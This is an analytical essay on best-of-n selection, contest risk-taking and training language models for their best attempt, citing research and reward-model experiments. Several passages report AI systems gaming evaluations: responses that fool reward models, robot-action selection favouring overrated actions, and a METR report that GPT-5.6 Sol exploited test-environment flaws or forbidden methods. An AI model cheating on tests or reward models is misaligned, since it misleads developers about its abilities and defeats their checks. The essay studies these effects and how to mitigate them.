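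Disappointment doesn't always mean a bad choice. Here the three options are equally good, so choosing any of them costs nothing. When the options differ, the best one wins more often and the disappointment shrinks, though slowly. With a gap of 1 between each option and the next, the chooser picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. With a gap of 2, those figures are 92 per cent and 0.21. (These come from a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler. An error in their original simulation had made the disappointment look much smaller.)

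Their remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what the chooser expected beforehand. In the ten-attempt example, the owner should halve every score. The same attempt still ranks first, but halving can change whether the owner should use it. If the owner already has a product with a quality of 1.5, a winner that scores 2.18 looks like an improvement but is probably worse, because its adjusted score is 1.09.

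### Two kinds of long shot

The adjustment can also change the winner if the judge scores some approaches more reliably than others. The next table compares three approaches, with ten attempts at each.

| Approach | Spread of quality (standard deviation) | Spread of error (standard deviation) | Winner's average score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
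| More variable quality | 1.73 | 1 | 3.08 | 2.31 |
| More variable errors | 1 | 1.73 | 3.08 | 0.77 |

The second and third approaches produce the same distribution of scores, so an owner who sees only scores can't tell them apart. Compared with the ordinary approach, the second more than doubles the winner's expected quality, while the third lowers it. An owner who keeps the highest-scoring attempt benefits from a greater spread in scores only if it comes from a greater spread in quality. A contestant who wants first place benefits equally whatever the source of the spread.

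An owner who knows how reliable the scores are for each approach can correct for this. A score of 4 from the third approach implies an expected quality of 1, while a score of 2.5 from the ordinary approach implies 1.25, so the owner should pick the attempt with the lower score. The owner has to check some attempts with a better test to learn how reliable the scores are.

### Attempts that fool the judge

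When the judge's errors are normally distributed, very large ones are rare, and extra attempts always raise the winner's expected quality. The result is different if some attempts earn a top score without doing the task. Suppose one attempt in ten does this and outscores every attempt that does the task. The chance that the winner hasn't done the task is then 1 − 0.9^n, which rises from 10 per cent with one attempt to 65 per cent with ten.

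The next table gives the winner's expected quality when a false attempt is worth 0, the same as an average honest attempt. In the last two columns, the judge scores honest attempts perfectly.

| Attempts | Perfect judge | Noisy judge | 1 in 100 fools the judge | 1 in 10 fools the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.39 | 0.54 |
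| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 1.53 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If one attempt in 100 fools the judge, the quality of the chosen attempt peaks at about 22 attempts and then falls. If one in ten fools it, the owner should stop at five. A judge fooled by 1 per cent of attempts is better than the noisy judge for a small batch but useless for a very large one.

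These figures assume that attempts fool the judge independently. If instead one task in ten has a flaw that every attempt exploits, the chance of a false winner stays at 10 per cent however many attempts the owner makes.

A pass-or-fail test creates a slightly different problem, because genuine and false successes get the same score and the owner has to choose among them at random. Let each attempt succeed with probability p and pass falsely with probability f. The chance that a chosen success is genuine is p/(p + f), and extra attempts don't change it. They only make it more likely that something passes. In Scherer's funding rule, the owner should now add attempt n + 1 as long as

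V × p × (1 − p − f)^n > c.

The next table repeats the earlier funding example, in which a success is worth 100 and an attempt costs 2, but adds a 10 per cent chance that an attempt passes falsely. A false success is worth nothing and does no further harm.

| Chance of a genuine success | Attempts worth funding, perfect test | Attempts worth funding, faulty test | Expected profit, perfect test | Expected profit, faulty test |
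|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6 | 5 | 83.3 | 67.5 |
| 0.20 | 11 | 7 | 69.4 | 47.2 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 8 | 49.5 | 25.6 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 6 | 24.3 | 8.8 |
| 0.03 | 14 | 3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

The faulty test hurts long shots most. When each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, false successes outnumber genuine ones by two to one. An owner who trusted the test and funded 18 attempts would see at least one pass 95 per cent of the time, but would get a genuine success only 32 per cent of the time and lose 4.5 on average. Making the attempts one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the first pass may be a false one.

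### Contests meant to find able people

A firm that uses a contest to decide whom to promote may pick someone who was merely lucky, even if it measures every result correctly. Hvide and Kristiansen (2000) studied this in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, a working paper published in a journal in 2003. In their model, if both contestants play safe, an able one always beats a less able one. Either can instead take a gamble that produces the best possible result if it succeeds and the worst if it fails. In their example, the gamble succeeds 25 per cent of the time for able contestants and 20 per cent for less able ones.

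Suppose the firm draws two contestants from a pool in which half the people are able. Both play safe, and an able person wins unless both contestants are less able, so the chance of an able winner is 75 per cent.

A less able contestant who plays safe can win only against another less able one, and such rivals become rarer as the pool improves. Once able people make up 60 per cent of the pool, the less able may as well gamble. Hvide and Kristiansen calculate that the chance of an able winner is then 74.4 per cent, slightly lower than with the weaker pool.

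That comparison understates the damage, because the better pool should have produced a better winner. When 59 per cent of the pool is able, nobody gambles and an able person wins 83 per cent of the time. At 61 per cent, the less able gamble and an able person wins 75 per cent of the time. The pool would have to be about 71 per cent able before an able person's chance of winning returned to 83 per cent.

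More contestants can do similar harm. If half the pool is able, adding a third contestant makes the less able gamble and lowers the chance of an able winner from 75 to 66.5 per cent. (The working paper prints 48.5 per cent, but its winning probabilities for each type of contestant imply 66.5.) With an unlimited number of contestants, everyone gambles and the chance falls to 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the firm picked a winner at random.

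These contestants have only one gamble available. Fang and Noe (2022), in *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?*, let them choose any fair gamble whose result can't fall below zero. Suppose one person in five is able, able people's results average four times as much as other people's, and the firm promotes only the winner. The formulas in an earlier version of the paper give these chances that the winner is able:

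| Candidates | If nobody gambles | With gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 49% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |

With two or three candidates, the less able ones gamble, but never for results high enough to beat an able rival, so they win only when no able candidate is present. With four or more, they start to challenge the able candidates, and adding more candidates no longer changes the chance that an able one wins. But Fang and Noe show that if the extra candidates are less likely to be able than the existing ones, admitting them can make the winner worse.

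The firm can also reduce the gambling by promoting more people. With ten candidates, about half of those promoted are able whether the firm promotes one, two or three. If it promotes four, the less able stop challenging the able. About 49 per cent of those promoted are then able, so the firm finds nearly all of the able candidates, since a field of ten is expected to contain two. A firm with only one vacancy could approve the top four and choose among them by lottery. The person chosen would be almost as likely to be able as the winner of a contest for a single place, and the candidates would gamble less.

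### Reward models under best-of-n

For language models, the judge is often a reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a limit on how much its errors can cost. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the expected shortfall from a chosen standard of good responses is at most

C/n + ε × √n.

Here ε is the reward model's typical error (the root mean square) on the language model's ordinary responses, and C is large when the language model rarely produces responses that meet the standard. As n grows, the first term falls because the attempts are more likely to include a good response, while the second rises because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates.

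The square root arises because the winner's squared error can't exceed the sum of the squared errors of all n responses, which averages n × ε². The winner's typical error is therefore at most ε × √n. This error grows much more slowly when errors are normally distributed, but Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the shortfall does grow at about the √n rate. Balancing the two terms makes the best n roughly proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the reward model's error justifies about 1.6 times as many attempts.

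They also propose a more cautious selection algorithm, which draws n responses and uses their scores to set a cutoff. It then accepts a response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, so a high score helps but doesn't guarantee selection. This limits how many times more likely a response can be to appear in the results than in the language model's own output. If the limit were ten times, responses that fooled the judge and made up 1 per cent of attempts could make up at most 10 per cent of the results, however large n was.

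The researchers tested both methods with several small language models. The next table gives the results for one of them, Phi-3-Mini, with 8,192 responses per problem. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy compared with a single response.

| Reward model (parameters) | School maths, best-of-n | School maths, cautious | Advanced maths, best-of-n | Advanced maths, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
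| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers to a school maths problem was worse than taking a single answer. The cautious method avoided this loss, but its gain was too small to distinguish from zero. With the two strongest reward models, ordinary best-of-n did slightly better than the cautious method on school maths. Llama-RM produced a much larger gain on advanced maths than Armo-RM, even though Armo-RM is the largest reward model.

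The comparison favours the cautious method in one respect, because the researchers chose its best setting for each case but kept n at 8,192 for ordinary best-of-n. With the weakest reward model, accuracy on school maths rose at first and then fell as n grew, so an owner could have avoided the loss by making fewer attempts. But the best n can differ from prompt to prompt, which makes it hard to know when to stop. Many of the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant.

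*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) treats a rise and then a fall in true quality as the usual pattern when selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possibilities: true quality can keep rising, fall from the start, or fall at first and then rise. An owner who tries a few small values of n therefore can't safely assume that the trend will continue.

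Another correction, soft best-of-n, chooses at random but gives higher-scoring attempts a better chance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots. As n grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. The researchers then fixed n at 75 and tried four degrees of randomness on 60 cases, with ten repetitions of each. No single setting was best for both safe task completion and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error. The researchers call the benefit modest.

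### When cheating counts as success

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a flaw in the test environment or used a method that the task ruled out.

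| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. Counting those runs as failures, METR's standard practice, may understate what the model could have done honestly. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research tasks were not far beyond those of other leading models, which makes the 270-hour figure hard to believe.

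These figures show that a model can produce enough false successes to change a result completely, at least on some tasks. They don't measure how often best-of-n would select a run that cheated, because METR wasn't choosing the best of several runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup, though METR thinks prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

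Detecting cheating before selecting a winner can make many more attempts worthwhile. In the earlier example, where one attempt in ten fools the judge, suppose a second check catches about nine in ten of those and rejects no honest attempts. The best number of attempts then rises from five to about 22, and the winner's expected quality rises from 0.69 to 1.53.

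## What training and selecting AI attempts by the best one does

Suppose a developer finishes training a model, then runs it ten times on a task and keeps the best result. The runs resemble a funder's projects, because no run gains anything by winning. Training has already fixed how often the model gambles, and the same ten attempts would have appeared if the developer had kept one at random. (A prompt saying that only the best attempt counts could still change what the model does.)

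Unlike selecting the best attempt, reinforcement learning changes the model. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and the developer's method turns the scores into credit. Training then makes the attempts with more credit more likely in future. Depending on how that conversion works, a group of attempts can resemble either a funder's projects or a contest.

### Own score, best score or first place

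The developer can credit each attempt with its own score, credit every attempt with the best score in its group, or credit only the attempt that ranks first. The next table applies these rules to two gambles from earlier sections, each of which succeeds 20 per cent of the time and otherwise scores 0. It gives the average credit for one attempt in a group of ten when the other nine are safe attempts that each score 1.

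| What earns credit | Safe attempt | Gamble that can score 1.01 | Gamble that can score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt's own score | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The best score in the group | 1 | 1.002 | 1.20 |
| Ranking first | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Crediting an attempt's own score discourages both gambles. Crediting the group's best score encourages each gamble by exactly what it adds for a funder, 0.002 for the gamble on an extra hundredth and 0.2 for the gamble on twice the score. Crediting first place doubles the credit for both, so the model learns to take one as readily as the other.

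Training a new model to imitate the best-of-n answers of an existing one in effect rewards rank alone, because every winning answer counts equally, however narrowly it won. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier research that does this. The practice is simpler than the training methods in the experiments below, none of which rewards rank alone.

Suppose the existing model takes the 1.01 gamble 5 per cent of the time. In groups of ten, gambles make up nearly 10 per cent of the winners, so a model that imitates the winners gambles about twice as often. After three rounds, it would gamble 30 per cent of the time. The rate would settle at 90 per cent, as in the earlier contest where ten rivals all followed one rule. In the research that Zhang and colleagues mention, a new model imitates the winning attempts of a fixed model, so the increase would happen only once.

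GRPO, a widely used training method, also somewhat resembles a contest. It subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the size of a winning margin. In a group with nine safe attempts that each score 1 and one gamble, the gamble gets a credit of 3 if it scores 1.01 and −3 if it scores 0. With a 20 per cent chance of success, its average credit is −1.8, so GRPO discourages it. With a 60 per cent chance, its average credit is 0.6, so GRPO encourages it even though its average score is only 0.61. This effect fades as gambles become common, because a single 0 in the group makes the difference between 1 and 1.01 negligible.

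### How pass@k moves effort to hard tasks

When attempts either pass or fail, the average best score in a group of k is the chance that at least one passes, called pass@k. By the first section's formula for independent attempts that each pass with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose training raises p by a tiny amount d. The chance that all k attempts fail is a product of k equal factors, each of which falls by d. Lowering one factor while the other k − 1 stay at 1 − p reduces the product by d × (1 − p)^(k−1), and there are k factors to lower. Pass@k therefore rises by

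k(1 − p)^(k−1) × d.

Training that rewards each attempt for its own score would count the same improvement as d, so pass@k multiplies the task's weight by k(1 − p)^(k−1). As in Scherer's funding rule, an attempt makes a difference only when all the others fail.

With k = 8, the weight is 0.06 for a task the model solves half the time and 5.6 for one it solves 5 per cent of the time. Training for pass@8 gives more weight than ordinary training to tasks with a success rate below about 26 per cent, and less to the rest.

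The value of p is unknown during training, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the weight from the results. If a model makes 16 attempts at a task and one passes, the estimated weight for pass@8 is 8. If four pass, it is about 1. If ten or more pass, it is zero, because any eight of the attempts would then include at least two successes, and the eight would still contain a success if one of those had failed.

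Effort moves only to hard tasks that the model sometimes solves. If a task has a success rate of 0.1 per cent, all 16 attempts in a group fail 98 per cent of the time, and the program then has no success to reinforce. A larger k gives a rare success more weight but doesn't make a group more likely to contain one.

For any single task, training for pass@k changes the size of the training update but not its direction. This agrees with the first section's result that when attempts pass or fail with known odds, the best approach for one attempt is also the best for many. Training for pass@k can still produce variety, because one model handles many tasks and often can't distinguish those that need different approaches.

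### Credit for beating the others

When scores are graded, the training objective is max@k, the expected best score among k attempts. The obvious method gives every attempt in a group the group's best score. This leads to what Zhang and colleagues call "hitchhiking", in which a poor attempt gets full credit because it was in the same group as a good one. The effect evens out over many groups but makes training noisy.

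*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) builds on a more precise rule. Each attempt gets credit for the amount by which it beats the best of the other k − 1 attempts, and none otherwise. On average, this trains the model in the same direction as giving every attempt the best score, because the two rules differ only by the best score among the other attempts, which doesn't depend on the attempt receiving the credit.

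Only the top attempt gets credit, and that credit equals its margin over the second-best attempt. This differs from a winner-take-all contest, where a contestant who wins by a hundredth collects the whole prize. Under the margin rule, the firm in the earlier patent race that beat its rival by one month would receive about $0.4 million instead of $100 million.

Training for max@k can still favour gambles with a low average. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that always scores 6 with one that averages 5 but whose best of two attempts averages 7.5. A gamble with an even chance of scoring 10 or 0 has those averages. Paired with a safe attempt that scores 6, the gamble raises the expected best score by 2, while a second safe attempt adds nothing. Paired with another gamble, it adds 2.5, but a safe attempt adds 3. A model trained for the best of two should therefore gamble 80 per cent of the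 time and play safe otherwise, for an expected best score of 7.6. A funder who could assign one safe attempt and one gamble would expect 8.

The rule that Takashiro and colleagues recommend has one more step. For the best of two, it credits each attempt with the average best score in pairs that include it, minus the average best score in pairs that leave it out. The credits in a group then add up to zero, which reduces the noise further without changing the average direction. The next table shows the credits for four attempts that score 2, 1, 1 and 0.

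| Score | Own score minus the group's average | Credit for the best of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.33 |

When credit depends on the best of two attempts, an ordinary score of 1 earns no more in this group than a 0. Trying for 2 and scoring 0 therefore loses nothing, even if the attempt might otherwise have scored 1.

If a model trains for the best of ten attempts and reaches the optimum, it takes the 1.01 gamble 57 per cent of the time. This raises the expected best score from 1 to 1.007 but lowers the average score to 0.55. Someone who keeps only the best attempt and doesn't mind producing the other nine gains slightly. In the earlier contest for first place, the expected best score fell to 0.97.

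### A dial between the average and the maximum

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a number of attempts. They train for

(1/β) × log E[e^(β × score)],

where E is the average over the model's attempts. When β is close to zero, this is almost the average score, and when β is very large, it is almost the highest score the model can produce.

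The formula prefers the gamble that can score 2 to a sure 1 once β exceeds about 1.4. For the gamble that can score 1.01, β has to exceed about 161. Jiang and colleagues tried values up to 8 and recommend 2, so their method would accept the first gamble and reject the second. Credit for first place does not distinguish between them. Unlike max@k, however, the formula values each attempt separately, so it does not reward a model for keeping some safe attempts in reserve.

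Risk-seeking training can also help when scores involve no luck. Jiang and colleagues tested a simple program that chose among 100 actions, each with a fixed score. At first, it strongly preferred actions around one that scored 0.6, although another scored 1. With β below 4, training settled on the action that scored 0.6, but with β of 4 or more it found the one that scored 1. The extra weight on high scores increased the effect of the rare occasions when the program tried something better. But very large values of β slowed training.

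### Effects on single-attempt accuracy

Several research groups have tested training language models for their best attempt, mostly on maths problems whose answers a program can check. The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for pass@k, with k set to 1, 2, 4 or 8, and tested them on five sets of maths problems. Training usually worked best when its k matched the number of attempts in the test. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school competition, the version trained with k = 1 did best with one attempt and the version trained with k = 8 did best with eight. The pattern was similar for a larger model with seven billion parameters, and the results also held on newer problems that the models could not have seen in their original training.

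Giving every attempt its group's best score instead produced worse results, which deteriorated as k grew. A funder's objective is therefore not enough, because credit also has to go to the attempts that earned it.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training for the logarithm of the success rate instead of pass@k for one chosen k, which amounts to combining pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3 and so on. The method is simple to apply because the program just divides the credit by the number of successful attempts instead of the total number. With more attempts per task, the training objective gets closer to the full logarithm.

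The table compares the percentage of tasks solved by this method and others in three sets of experiments. PKPO, by Walder and Karkhanis, trains for pass@k or max@k by giving each attempt credit for beating the others. MaxPO, by Takashiro and colleagues, is the version in which the credits add up to zero. The maze solver was a model with three million parameters, and both sets of maths tests used Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

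| Test | Training method | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (16 attempts) | GRPO | 39.6 | 41.3 |
| | PKPO for the best of 16 | 74.5 | 76.7 |
| | Maximum likelihood | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| Five maths tests (256 attempts) | GRPO | 40.7 | 69.3 |
| | PKPO for the best of 2 | 37.2 | 70.6 |
| | MaxPO for the best of 2 | 39.9 | 74.3 |
| Six maths tests (32 attempts) | GRPO | 26.6 | 45.3 |
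| | A pass@k method by Mahdavi and colleagues | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| | Risk-sensitive, β = 2 | 28.6 | 48.3 |

The methods that train for pass@k or max@k solved slightly fewer maths problems than GRPO with one attempt, and more with many attempts. MaxPO lost 0.8 percentage points with one attempt and gained 5 with 256, while PKPO lost 3.5 and gained only 1.3. In a separate test, training MaxPO for k = 4 instead of k = 2 lowered accuracy with one attempt and raised it with 256.

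However, single-attempt accuracy doesn't have to fall. Risk-sensitive training improved both figures for this model, but barely changed single-attempt accuracy for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In the mazes, PKPO's single-attempt accuracy was nearly double GRPO's. Putting more weight on hard tasks can help a model learn to solve them reliably in one attempt.

### Why a pass@k method lost at its own k

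In the mazes, PKPO training for the best of 16 scored more than 15 percentage points lower than maximum likelihood training when both had 16 attempts. This may be because the methods weight easy and hard tasks differently.

| Success rate on the task | GRPO | Best of 16 | Maximum likelihood, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 13.8 | 72 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 7.4 | 20 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
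| 50% | 2.0 | 0.0005 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 0 | 1.1 |

Training for the best of 16 attempts does little to improve a model on a task once it solves that task a quarter of the time, because 16 attempts would then succeed 99 per cent of the time. Maximum likelihood training puts more weight on hard tasks but still improves the model on easy ones. What a model learns from a maze it solves half the time may also help it with harder mazes, and training for the best of 16 loses most of that learning.

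This explanation is incomplete, because PKPO's accuracy rose by only 2 points between one attempt and 16. It would have risen steeply if PKPO had left many mazes with a success rate of about a quarter, so the model must have solved most mazes either nearly every time or almost never. A method that succeeded in training for the best of 16 would not produce that pattern, which suggests that the problem was how PKPO assigned credit, not its goal.

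Jiang and colleagues found that PKPO also did poorly on maths. They argue that the model quickly loses variety because PKPO never gives negative credit. The comparison with MaxPO supports this explanation, because MaxPO trains for the same goal but gives some attempts negative credit, and it did better at every number of attempts tested. The maze result is therefore good evidence for maximum likelihood training over PKPO, but weak evidence against training for the k that the owner will use.

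Maximum likelihood training also did well on language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem, it matched or beat GRPO on four maths tests. With many attempts, it beat both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect judge to pick out a correct answer, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same accuracy.

### More varied or more reckless

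Two of these papers measured variety directly, though neither sorted the attempts by approach. Zhang and colleagues found that training with a larger k kept entropy higher, meaning the model spread its probability over more possible next words. Higher entropy can reflect different approaches to a problem or just different wordings of the same approach.

Jiang and colleagues sampled 1,024 solutions to each problem and counted the different final answers. Risk-sensitive training produced considerably more different answers than GRPO did. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to more varied reasoning, which is plausible. But each problem has only one correct answer, so at most one of the additional answers to it can be right, and the count could just as well have risen because the model made more mistakes.

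Comparing individual problems is more informative, and shows that risk-sensitive training made the model better than GRPO did at hard problems but slightly less dependable on easy ones. On 8 per cent of problems, GRPO never succeeded while risk-sensitive training succeeded up to 40 per cent of the time. The opposite happened on 3 per cent. Risk-sensitive training made occasional mistakes on 3 per cent of problems that GRPO always solved, and the reverse was true of 1 per cent.

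We can't learn much about reckless attempts from a pass-or-fail maths test, because a wild guess and a careful argument with one slip both score 0. Graded scores would be better. Zhang and colleagues gave wrong answers 0 and correct answers between 0.5 and 1, with shorter correct answers scoring higher. Cutting the reasoning short is a natural gamble under this rule, because it can raise the score of a correct answer but makes a mistake more likely. They report that training for max@k improved the best score much as training for pass@k had, but they don't analyse whether the model took this gamble.

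A direct test would offer a model a known safe approach and a known gamble, then train some copies with credit for their own score, some with credit for the group's best score and some with credit for first place. If the model responds to credit as calculated, only credit for first place should make it gamble as often when success scores 1.01 as when it scores 2.

### Long shots at open problems

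Unsolved mathematical problems are a good case for many attempts because success is rare and valuable. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems. AI solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. Across all attempts, it reportedly solved five, at a cost of more than $220,000.

That is at least $44,000 per solved problem, including the cost of the failures. A funder who valued a solution at more than this could consider the money well spent. But the average is a poor guide to what the next solution would cost, because the easiest problems were probably solved first.

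The increase from two to five could be the gain from making more attempts in parallel, but the totals fit other explanations equally well. If every problem had the same chance of being solved in each run, about two and a half runs like the first would solve five on average. But the additional attempts may have used different models, better instructions or more computing time each, and any of these could solve a problem that simple repetition would not. The totals also don't show what a single, much longer attempt at each problem would have achieved for the same money.

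Isolating the gain would require running one model repeatedly on all 68 problems, with the same instructions and budget each time, and counting the solved problems after each round. Takashiro and colleagues did this for school and competition maths by sampling 1,024 answers to each problem. At the prices of the Erdős attempts, even ten rounds could be very expensive.

### Using a best-of-k model for one attempt

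A developer may train a model for the best of eight attempts because benchmarks allow that many, even though most users run it once. The earlier example of approaches A and B shows what those users lose. Suppose A works on 60 per cent of tasks and B, independently, on 30 per cent. The model can't predict which will work on a given task, so it can only choose how often to try each. The next table gives the chance of at least one success when the model is trained as well as possible for one, two or eight attempts.

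| Trained for | How often it tries A | One attempt | Two attempts | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 100% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Best of two | 78% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 70.4% |
| Best of eight | 54% | 46.3% | 59.7% | 71.8% |

Training for the best of two attempts makes the model mix approaches A and B in the same proportions that two identical copies should use when they can't communicate. Training for the best of eight makes it try B almost as often as A. This works well with eight attempts, but someone who makes only one attempt has a 46 per cent chance of success instead of 60 per cent. With two attempts, the model trained for eight still does slightly worse than one that always tries A.

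A user with eight attempts loses only 1.4 percentage points by choosing the model trained for two attempts over the one trained for eight, but a user with one attempt loses 7 points by making the opposite choice. A developer who doesn't know how many attempts users will make therefore has reason to train for a small number of attempts, k. Takashiro and colleagues settled on k = 2 as the best balance in their experiments.

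Users can sometimes recover the lost accuracy. Both mixed models in the table still try A more often than B, so if a user could make either one always take its more common approach, accuracy would return to 60 per cent. Setting a language model to choose its most likely words roughly does this, although the most likely words don't always lead to the most likely approach. With graded scores, the same setting can make results worse. The model trained for the best of ten in the 1.01 example gambles 57 per cent of the time, so the setting could make it always gamble, which would lower its average score from 0.55 to 0.20.
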